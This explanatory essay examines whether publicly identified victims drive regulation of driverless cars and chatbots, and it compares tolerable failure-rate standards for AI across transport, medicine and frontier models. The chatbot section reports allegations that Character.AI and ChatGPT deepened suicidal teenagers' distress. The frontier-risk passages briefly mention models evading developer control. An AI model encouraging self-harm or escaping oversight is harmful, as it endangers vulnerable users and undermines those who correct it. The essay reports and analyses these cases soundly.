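Regulators and companies have often acted after an AI system harmed someone the public came to know about. But they have also acted when nobody was hurt, and have let systems keep running after widely reported harm. In the driving cases, a system fault or the company's conduct explains the response at least as well as public knowledge of the victim does. Identified victims probably mattered more in the chatbot cases, partly because their families could sue.

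| Driving case | Harm | Did the public know the victim? | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | Pedestrian killed | By name | Arizona suspended Uber's tests after 8 days |
| Pony.ai, October 2021 | None | No victim | California withdrew its permit |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Pedestrian badly injured | Widely, but not by name | California suspended its driverless permits after 22 days |
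| Waymo, October 2025 | Cat killed | By name | No restriction |
| Waymo, January 2026 | Child slightly injured | Not by name | Federal investigation, no restriction |
| Waymo, November 2026 | None | No victim | California barred its cars from freeways within a week |

### Elaine Herzberg and Uber's test cars

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, and news outlets around the world reported her name. Uber stopped all its road tests the next day. Police released video of the crash on March 21, and five days later Arizona's governor, who had encouraged Uber to come to the state, suspended its testing there.

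These cars were worrying regardless of who the victim was. The press estimated that the fleet had driven about 3 million miles, and even one fatal crash that early was a warning sign.

The investigation produced much stronger evidence than the mileage. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (National Transportation Safety Board), reconstructed the last few seconds:

1. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was traveling at 44 mph.
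2. The software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other".
3. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore couldn't work out that she was walking into the car's path.
4. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any braking, to prevent hard stops over false alarms.
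5. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

A backup driver was supposed to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking.

Nothing in Uber's crash record had pointed to this. The company logged 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its backup drivers told investigators that they routinely came across jaywalkers. Presumably alert drivers or luck had prevented a collision with one until then.

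By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car, removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's automatic braking on and changed the software to expect people to cross mid-block. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. These changes would have made sense even if the victim had been anonymous or the car had narrowly missed her.

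The governor had invited Uber into Arizona, so he may also have acted to avoid blame. The NTSB named the backup driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

Arizona's suspension after Herzberg's death applied only to Uber, and Waymo opened a paid robotaxi service in the Phoenix suburbs that December. This suggests that the death did not lead the state to demand near-perfect safety from every driverless car.

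### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Cruise, its car could not avoid hitting her. The software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and moved the car forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, met with Cruise the next day. The DMV later wrote in its suspension order that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. It learned from another agency that the car had then moved again, and it received the full footage on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately.

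The California DMV gave several grounds, including that the cars might be unable to respond safely after hitting a pedestrian and that Cruise had "misrepresented" information about the safety of its technology.

The timing suggests that officials were reacting to more than the woman's injury. They knew about it within a day but left the permits in place for three weeks. During that time, they learned that the car had kept driving with her underneath it and that the company had not told them. The timing doesn't rule out sympathy as a cause, because the dragging also made the case more horrifying.

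Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its conduct. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm found staff had intended to show regulators the full video, but connection problems sometimes prevented this. Nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead officials. But the firm criticized Cruise for failing to understand what regulators needed to know.

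Cruise's cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver. Based on Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have about one crash with a serious injury or death over that distance. One serious crash therefore did not prove that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than people, especially since a human driver had hit the woman first. But a regulator can make this calculation only if it trusts the company's reports, and Cruise cast doubt on the rest of its record by withholding the worst part of one crash.

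Cruise also had a difficult relationship with San Francisco before the crash. The City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes that the city had already asked a second state regulator to set safety requirements before letting robotaxis expand.

The company halted driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. This was the harshest outcome of the six driving cases, though news reports did not name the victim.

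### Closed freeways and no injuries

The DMV's order against Waymo took effect on November 11, 2026, and became public on November 17. In a statement to the broadcaster KQED, printed in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department called the company's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working.

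Besides the three cars that entered a closure near Burlingame, the department cited a Waymo that appeared to try to get past Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo had gradually resumed freeway rides from late July after the May suspension, according to Sataua, so the problem returned within a few months.

The order will stay in force until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo responded by pausing freeway rides in its other markets too. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas. It kept operating on ordinary streets, where it says it provides more than half a million rides a week.

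This order protects road workers whom no Waymo had yet hit, so it is a clear case of a regulator acting for statistical lives. In an earlier case, described in a California State Assembly analysis, a Pony.ai test car hit a center divider and a traffic sign in October 2021, and the DMV swiftly withdrew the company's permit. When the analysis was written, the DMV had taken only two actions against self-driving companies.

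Publicity may still have pushed the DMV to act. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a popular video of the car trying to pass the patrol officers, and a construction-zone ride in May had also gone viral. If officials respond to public attention, a victim is only one of several things that can attract it. But a dangerous fault that comes back after a repair is sufficient reason for the order, even without publicity.

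### Will society accept a death?

In October 2025, an interviewer at a technology conference in San Francisco asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, to suppose that robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall but that a Waymo was directly involved in a fatal crash. The interviewer then asked whether society would accept a death potentially caused by a robot. The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death* reports that she said it would.

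"I think that society will," Mawakana replied. She added that the challenge was making sure society held companies to a high enough standard, and that Waymo plans for "when" such a crash will happen, not "whether". The headline left out the premise that total deaths had fallen, which makes her sound more careless than she was. Given that premise, she was predicting that people would accept a positive risk balance.

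The same week, a Waymo in San Francisco's Mission District ran over KitKat, a cat who lived in a corner shop and was well known in the neighborhood. Residents built a shrine, and a city supervisor called for local votes on whether to allow driverless cars. KitKat had a name, a face and a story, like the victims in the early donation experiments. Despite the outcry, the state imposed no restriction, and in November Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California.

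In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Federal regulators opened an investigation, but the cars kept running. Waymo's claim that a human driver would have hit the child harder may have helped.

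Neither case tests Mawakana's prediction, because no person died. The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer expects the public to be much stricter. He told Sataua that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. Taken literally, that means at least a hundred times as safe, far more than the four to five times people implicitly asked for in the Korean and Chinese surveys.

### Two teenagers and their chatbots

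Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations on Character.AI, a service where users chat with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in OpenAI's ChatGPT, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Both families alleged that the chatbots had deepened their sons' distress instead of directing the boys to help. Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, told a US Senate subcommittee about their sons in September 2025.

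The cause of these deaths is harder to establish than the cause of Herzberg's. OpenAI denied responsibility in court and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot was to blame for Sewell's death.

The companies' main changes came after the lawsuits:

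- Character.AI announced new protections for minors on the day Garcia's suit became public, about eight months after Sewell's death. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats at all.
- OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It added parental controls in September 2025 and began estimating users' ages in January 2026. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, although some users were strongly attached to it.

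In October 2025, California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. A state senator had introduced it about three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia spoke in support of it. The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

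The law sets no maximum failure rate. On the same day, the governor vetoed a much stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. No company could promise that, so the bill came close to requiring zero risk. The governor objected that it might amount to a total ban for minors. Even with two grieving families in the news, he gave weight to young people who might benefit from the technology.

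### How many users were at risk, and how many did chatbots help?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also reported that in deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, its newest model responded as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%, but these test results don't show by how much.

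Some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. More than 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, and ChatGPT's weekly users were about a tenth of the world's population. If they faced the average risk, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year. This estimate is very rough because users differ from the general population in age, country and health. By this estimate, if ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year.

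Families could identify some of the people a chatbot harmed because the conversations were still on those people's phones. The people it helped are harder to find. The best-known attempt to find them is a survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, published in 2024, of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Thirty reported that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Because the survey relied on self-reports and had no comparison group, it can't show how many would have recovered anyway. The same caution applies to the deaths, since nobody knows what would have happened to Sewell or Adam without a chatbot.

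Character.AI's ban affected up to 2 million young people, since the company had about 20 million monthly users and said fewer than 10% were under 18. The ban may have protected some of them and taken away a source of comfort from others, but there are no good estimates of either number.

Other pressures could explain the ban. Several more families had sued, and the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. Parents also tend to be stricter about risks to children than to adults. But these cases fit the identified-victim explanation better than the driving cases do, because the parents' accounts were central to the Senate hearing and the campaign for SB 243.

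Legal incentives could explain the families' influence without any psychological bias. A family that has lost a son and has a record of his conversations with a chatbot can sue. Someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide has no legal claim, and the company receives nothing for having helped. A company that cared only about money would therefore give extra weight to identified victims, even if its managers and the public considered every death equally important.

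### What do 1,901 incidents add?

A study of company disclosures gives some support to this legal explanation. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. For 1,901 of them, they could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk to investors before the incident and whether it did so afterwards.

Companies never disclosed the risk type in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organizations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that harms to the general public rarely give anyone a claim against the company, so they don't become a financial risk that investors need to know about. But incidents that harm society also differ in kind, since many involve disinformation or concentrated power, risks that companies seldom disclose,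 regardless of who is harmed.

The study also suggests that most single incidents change little, at least in what companies tell investors. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, or about 1%, led a company to revise its risk disclosures to mention the incident. Tesla did so after a fatal crash in 2022. Allmendinger and colleagues mention larger reactions outside these filings, such as Cruise's recall of the software in all 950 of its cars, and attribute them to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

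The study does not report how often the public knew a victim's name. It records whether an incident harmed an individual, a group, an organization, society or nature, and its public dataset replaces private people's names with placeholders. The study also excludes companies that don't file reports with the US securities regulator. One of these is OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

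### The cases nobody hears about

This section covers only cases that became known, so it can't show how often a known victim leads to stricter rules. In these cases, regulators sometimes acted without a victim and sometimes left a system running after it had harmed someone. An identified victim could still make action more likely, just as smoking makes lung cancer more likely although some smokers never get it and some non-smokers do.

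Two kinds of cases are missing, and including them would affect the conclusion in opposite directions. The first is injuries that drew little attention and led to no official action. Somebody knew who was hurt in each of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, but few of the crashes became national news, and California's freeway restrictions followed incidents with no reported injury. Counting the injury crashes would weaken the link between identified victims and official action, although another driver was probably at fault in many of them.

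The second kind, mistakes that hurt nobody and prompted no action, would strengthen the link. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found hundreds of incidents in which Waymo's cars allegedly blocked emergency crews, failed to yield to pedestrians or drove into floodwater. Most had no known victim, and few seem to have led to an official order. Many more must have gone unrecorded. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill failed.

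Incident databases can't fill this gap, because they rely on news coverage and journalists are more likely to report incidents with a sympathetic victim. The crash reports that robotaxi companies must send to the federal government would be a better source, since they include crashes that never made the news. Researchers could match crashes with similar faults and injuries, then check whether regulators were more likely to investigate or order a recall when the press had identified the victim. This method would leave out near misses, but it would come much closer to isolating the effect of a known victim than any comparison of famous cases.

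## What failure rates do regulators accept from AI?

Regulators rarely state a failure rate they will accept from AI. The EU suggests one death per 10 million hours for driverless vehicles, but lets manufacturers use another measure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged the first autonomous diagnostic system against explicit error targets. California, New York and the EU regulate the most capable general models, but none specifies a tolerable probability of disaster.

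### Tests for tolerable risk

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) identifies four tests for whether a risk is tolerable in ISO 21448, an international standard for assisted and automated driving. Older industries developed these tests long before driverless cars existed. Each test uses a different benchmark, so the same car can pass one and fail another.

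The best-known limits are in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE considers a yearly risk of death unacceptable, in all but exceptional cases, if it is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. In between, whoever creates the risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means paying for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

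ALARP gives extra weight to statistical lives, even when there is no identified victim. Suppose a better sensor would prevent one death every two years in the billion-mile fleet and cost $10 million a year. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, the benefit is $7.1 million a year, so a standard cost-benefit test would reject the sensor. But HSE has suggested that a measure protecting the public may be worth 2 to 10 times its measured benefit, depending on how high the risk is. Even at a factor of 2, the sensor would be worth up to $14.2 million a year, and the company would have to buy it.

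Minimum endogenous mortality, a test from the European railway standard EN 50126, starts from the people least likely to die:

1. In rich countries, children aged 5 to 15 have the lowest death rate, which the standard puts at 2 in 10,000 a year.
2. The standard assumes that a person is exposed to as many as 20 technical systems.
3. Each system may therefore add no more than a twentieth of that rate, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

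French railways use a simpler rule, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe it as a comparison with existing or previous systems. Applied to robotaxis, the rule would require the first ones to match human drivers, but later ones might have to match the first robotaxis, so it could become stricter with each generation.

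BMW used a positive risk balance as the test for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, write the condition as:

*k* × (system's injury rate) < (human injury rate), where *k* is greater than 1

The system has to meet this condition separately for all injuries, for severe or fatal injuries, and for deaths, so fewer minor injuries can't offset more deaths. In the paper's illustration, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, a combined rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If *k* were 2, the system would have to stay below 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent, which is reasonable only if the human figure leaves them out too.

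These limits are easier to compare when they are all expressed in deaths per billion miles. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or roughly 9,600 miles per person. If one driverless fleet did all of that driving, the tests would allow approximately:

| Test | Limit | Deaths allowed per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Below the human rate | Under 12 |
| At least as good as human drivers | The human rate | 12 |
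| HSE, upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 people a year | 10 |
| Positive risk balance with *k* = 2 | Below half the human rate | Under 6 |
| At least as good as the fleet in the billion-mile example | That fleet's rate | 2.4 |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 1 in 100,000 people a year | 1 |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million people a year | 0.1 |

The strictest limit is over a hundred times lower than the loosest. American drivers had 12 deaths per billion miles in 2024, which would exceed even HSE's upper limit, though HSE does not apply it to ordinary traffic. A fleet with a fifth of that death rate would still cause more than twice as many deaths as minimum endogenous mortality allows. An agency that wanted to demand near-perfect machines could therefore justify the demand with an established test, without thinking about any particular victim.

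### One death per 10 million hours

The clearest number is in EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles. A footnote suggests an "indicative" limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for cars, trucks, buses and coaches. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

At an average of 30 miles per hour, the European limit is equivalent to 3.3 deaths per billion miles. The fleet in the billion-mile example, with 2.4 deaths, would meet the limit at that speed. It would fail at average speeds above about 42 miles per hour, because it would cover more miles, and so cause more deaths, in each hour. American drivers at 30 miles per hour cause about 3.6 deaths per 10 million hours, so the European limit would be fairly demanding for an American city.

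No manufacturer could demonstrate this rate before launch through test driving alone. The manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death for 95% confidence, by the reasoning Kalra and Paddock applied to miles. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving 11 hours a day, would take five years to drive that many hours.

That fleet size matters because the EU also limits most types of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, 1,500 vehicles would cause about 0.6 deaths a year. The cap limits the damage if the manufacturer's estimate is wrong, and it may protect the public more than a non-binding footnote. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the cap for cars that park themselves, but these cars must stay at or below 30 km/h and avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. Avoiding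 every collision is much easier at parking speed, where a car can stop almost at once.

The binding part of the EU rules requires the manufacturer to show that, compared with human drivers, its vehicle does not increase risk overall or in any "safety relevant" traffic scenario. The scenario requirement is stricter than a positive risk balance. If human drivers would cause 12 deaths, including 0.3 from hitting stopped emergency vehicles, and an automated fleet would cause 2.4, including 0.5 from such crashes, the fleet would save 9.6 lives and still fail. In practice, the manufacturer would probably repair the fault or keep the vehicles off the roads where it matters, so the fleet could still save at least some of those lives.

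It is less clear which human driver should be the standard. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) note in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that the EU defines "unreasonable" risk by comparison with a competently and carefully driven vehicle, without defining risk or safety. But the rate suggested in the footnote comes from accident data that include careless and drunk drivers, so a vehicle could meet it and still be more dangerous than a careful driver.

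### Careful and competent drivers in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government consulted on draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), where it acknowledged that expecting no collisions would be unrealistic.

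The draft contains ten principles but no numerical limit. Vehicles should, for example, obey traffic law, respond early to hazards and adapt to the weather. They should also avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk for any group of road users, which leaves more room for judgment than the EU's requirement that risk not rise in any relevant scenario.

Officials considered requiring self-driving vehicles to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to match the safest drivers, but saw several problems. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results. Police records miss some collisions, and risk varies between roads. Collision figures also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorize a vehicle.

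Judging behavior instead of numbers creates a different problem, because somebody must decide what careful driving looks like. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a standard based on drivers good enough to train as driving examiners. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a method in which expert assessors rate people's driving and researchers turn the ratings into acceptable ranges. So far the method has covered only how closely to follow another car on a highway. The transport industry body ITS UK supported the British draft, but in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) it asked for clear definitions and objective metrics.

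If Koopman is right that unimpaired Americans cause about 5 deaths per billion miles, a fleet that caused 8 would fail the careful-driver standard in America, even though it would save 4 lives per billion miles compared with average drivers. The British standard is probably stricter, because British roads have only about 5 deaths per billion miles even with careless drivers included. The draft principles require any comparison to represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, so being safer than American drivers would not be enough by itself for Waymo to meet the standard.

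Regulators here appear to be turning away vehicles that would save lives, but it isn't obvious that they are responding to identifiable victims. British law already expects human drivers to be careful and competent, and the previous government proposed holding self-driving vehicles to the same standard. In a public consultation on that proposal, 56% of respondents agreed and 39% did not, some because they wanted a higher standard.

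The government decided against a higher standard in 2026. It argued that nobody had defined one, that it would go beyond the international rules, and that it would delay the vehicles and their expected safety benefits. Such a delay would harm statistical lives. The consultancy DG Cities had reported that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. The decision is therefore evidence against the third link in the argument, that regulators follow the public's demands, because ministers who wanted only to satisfy the public would have had a reason to choose the stricter option.

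### The new UN rules and American law

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News (2026) reported that a vehicle must match or exceed a competent human driver. The draft relied on a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than one fixed performance number, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

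There are two sets of rules, a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a Global Technical Regulation that other countries can write into their own law. Both sets exclude systems that modify themselves by learning on the road, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. The British government expected the UN Regulation to come into force in early 2027.

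The United States supported the UN rules, but those rules do not change American law by themselves. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval of how safely a car drives itself. NHTSA can order a recall over a defect that poses an "unreasonable" risk to safety. Federal law does not define "unreasonable" as a maximum rate of deaths or crashes, and it does not require a driverless car to be safer than a human driver. A fleet can therefore start operating without proving that it has a positive risk balance, unless a state demands proof.

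### How many diagnoses may a machine miss?

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to blood vessels in the eye that can cause blindness. If it detects more than mild disease, the patient is referred to a specialist, and otherwise the patient is advised to return in a year.

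Abràmoff and colleagues reported the main trial in *npj Digital Medicine* that year. It had two targets:

- a sensitivity of 85%, meaning that the system detects at least 85% of patients who have the disease
- a specificity of 82.5%, meaning that it correctly clears at least 82.5% of patients who do not have it

The trial recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and 819 had usable results. The system detected 173 of the 198 patients with the disease (a sensitivity of 87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). The margin of error for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could have been slightly below the target.

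A system that misses 15% of cases should be compared with what happens to patients without it, even though that rate sounds far worse than a car that kills someone every few hundred million miles. The FDA noted that about half of Americans with diabetes do not see an eye doctor each year. In 1,000 patients like those in the trial, about 240 would have the disease. If half were never examined, 120 cases would go undetected even if eye doctors caught every case they saw. A system that examined everyone and only just met its target would miss 36.

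Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye doctors detected between 33% and 73% of cases in an ordinary eye examination. At 73%, they would find about 175 of the 240. The FDA's targets were therefore much stricter than a positive risk balance on missed cases alone would require. But a system with 82.5% specificity would also send about 133 healthy people in every 1,000 to a specialist, which takes up appointments and worries them needlessly.

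The agency has not made these targets a general limit for medical AI. Its rules for this kind of software require companies to test sensitivity and specificity but set no minimum for either. In 2020 it cleared a rival system, EyeArt, with a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of about 88%. Most AI devices reach the American market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, a test similar to the French railways' rule.

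The error rate the FDA accepts also depends on who makes the final decision. In 2024 it authorized DermaSensor, which helps primary care doctors check suspicious spots for skin cancer. The device detected about 96% of cancers but correctly cleared only about 21% of harmless spots. Its many false alarms are more acceptable because a doctor decides what to do next, and because a missed melanoma can be fatal.

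### What counts as a catastrophe?

The rules for the most capable general models define very large harms but set no limit on how likely those harms may be. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

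Large developers must publish how they assess these risks and which capability thresholds they use, such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, and the state does not decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.

HSE regards an industrial site as intolerable if it has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident of the same size, killing 50 people or more. If California applied this limit to each developer, ten developers at the limit would together have about a 1 in 500 chance of such an incident each year. Legislators might find that too high or too low, but they could debate a specific figure, whereas "foreseeable and material" could mean a chance of 1 in 100 to one person and 1 in a million to another.

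New York came closer to setting a limit on risk. The first version of its RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The final version takes effect in January 2027 and relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

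The EU asks the most of developers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign the safety chapter to set criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable. They must define measurable tiers of risk based on capabilities, allow a safety margin, and hold back a model whose risks they find unacceptable. They may include probability estimates, but the code does not require them or set a maximum probability. As with driverless cars, the EU lets the company propose the criteria. A carmaker must show that its vehicle adds no risk compared with a human driver, but nobody has an equivalent baseline for a system that might help to start a pandemic.

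### Proposals with a number

Some researchers have suggested limits on the probability of an AI disaster. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, has proposed a limit of about 1 in 100 million a year for human extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, that limit allows 82 expected deaths a year. Each person's risk would be a hundredth of what Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers broadly acceptable.

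By HSE's standard for large accidents, however, the proposal is lenient. HSE's limit of a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people works out to 0.01 expected deaths a year. Holding expected deaths at that level would allow a 1 in 100 million chance per year of an attack that killed a million people, and about a 1 in 800 billion chance of one that killed everybody. No one could verify a probability that low, and HSE never meant its limit to apply to events that large.

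The physicist Max Tegmark has urged companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced AI, much as Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance had been above roughly three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that limit equaled about 7,000 expected deaths. Tegmark's proposal would give the public an estimate, but someone would still have to decide what probability is tolerable.

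In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies first state what probability and severity of harm they can tolerate, then use that to decide which capabilities need stronger safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on capabilities, because these are easier to test than the probability of a disaster. Koessler et al. think regulators should eventually set the tolerable risk. Starting from a stated level of risk seems better than using capability thresholds alone, since it would show how much danger a company thinks its safeguards leave.

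### Do unidentifiable victims lead to lax limits?

If people care too little about statistical lives, we would expect them to tolerate too much risk from a technology whose victims they can't picture. Although the next person a robotaxi kills is as unknown as the victims of a future AI-assisted attack, people can easily picture a pedestrian at a crossing, and they may remember Elaine Herzberg. No one has yet died in a pandemic that an AI model helped to start, and such a pandemic could kill anyone. On this argument, the same bias makes society too strict with driverless cars and too lenient with the most capable models.

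The difference between the rules for driverless cars and those for general models seems to fit the identifiable victim effect. Europe and Britain require driverless cars to be at least as safe as a human driver, while California's SB 53 lets developers of general models choose their own risk thresholds. Suppose a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that killed a million people. The expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, about 40 times that of the fleet in the billion-mile example, and SB 53 would not prohibit the model's release.

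However, a rule without a numerical limit is not necessarily too lax. Judging that requires knowing how likely a disaster is, how much a stricter rule would reduce the risk, and what benefits it would delay, possibly including new medicines. Expert estimates of the likelihood of disaster alone differ by many orders of magnitude. Britain also left a numerical limit out of its rules for cars, even though road accidents are easy to picture.

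Missing data is the simplest alternative explanation. Transport officials have decades of accident records and still doubt that they could test a numerical target. Officials who regulate general models have no comparable record of catastrophes, and developers hold much of the evidence about what their models can do. It is therefore more practical for these officials to rely on tests of a model's capabilities than on estimates of the probability of a catastrophe.

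But a lack of data can't fully explain why legislators have not said how much risk they would tolerate. HSE's limits are judgments about acceptable risk, which people can make before measuring a particular site's risk. A law could state a limit and require developers to explain how they know they are below it. The main drawback is that a company could choose optimistic assumptions, and officials might not be able to prove it wrong.

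Lobbying explains what happened to particular bills better than the identifiable victim effect does. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024 after Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar ban during negotiations after it passed, and its maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The potential victims were equally hard to picture before and after these changes, so the effect can't explain why the rules became weaker. It might explain why so few voters objected. The governors may also have believed that strict rules would drive away a valuable industry or slow useful research.

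Nuclear power and aviation are the strongest evidence against the argument. In 1986 the US nuclear regulator set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, or roughly 1 in 2 million a year. By then, radiation from an American commercial reactor had not killed any identified member of the public. Aviation regulators require each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about once in a billion flight hours.

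Regulators can therefore set very strict limits even when the victims are unidentifiable. Nuclear and aviation engineers can estimate the reliability of individual parts, which supports the missing-data explanation. Many people also dread radiation and plane crashes. People respond weakly to large numbers, which could make them too relaxed about a catastrophe whether or not they can picture its victims.

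The explanations lead to different predictions. If the obstacle is a lack of data, numerical limits should appear as tests and incident reports improve, even if nobody has been hurt. If lobbying is the main cause, bills should keep losing their strictest provisions between introduction and signature, especially where the industry is powerful. If identifiable victims matter most, the rules should tighten sharply after the first deaths with known victims, and much less after a near miss that reveals the same danger.

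## Is it wrong to give identified victims more weight?

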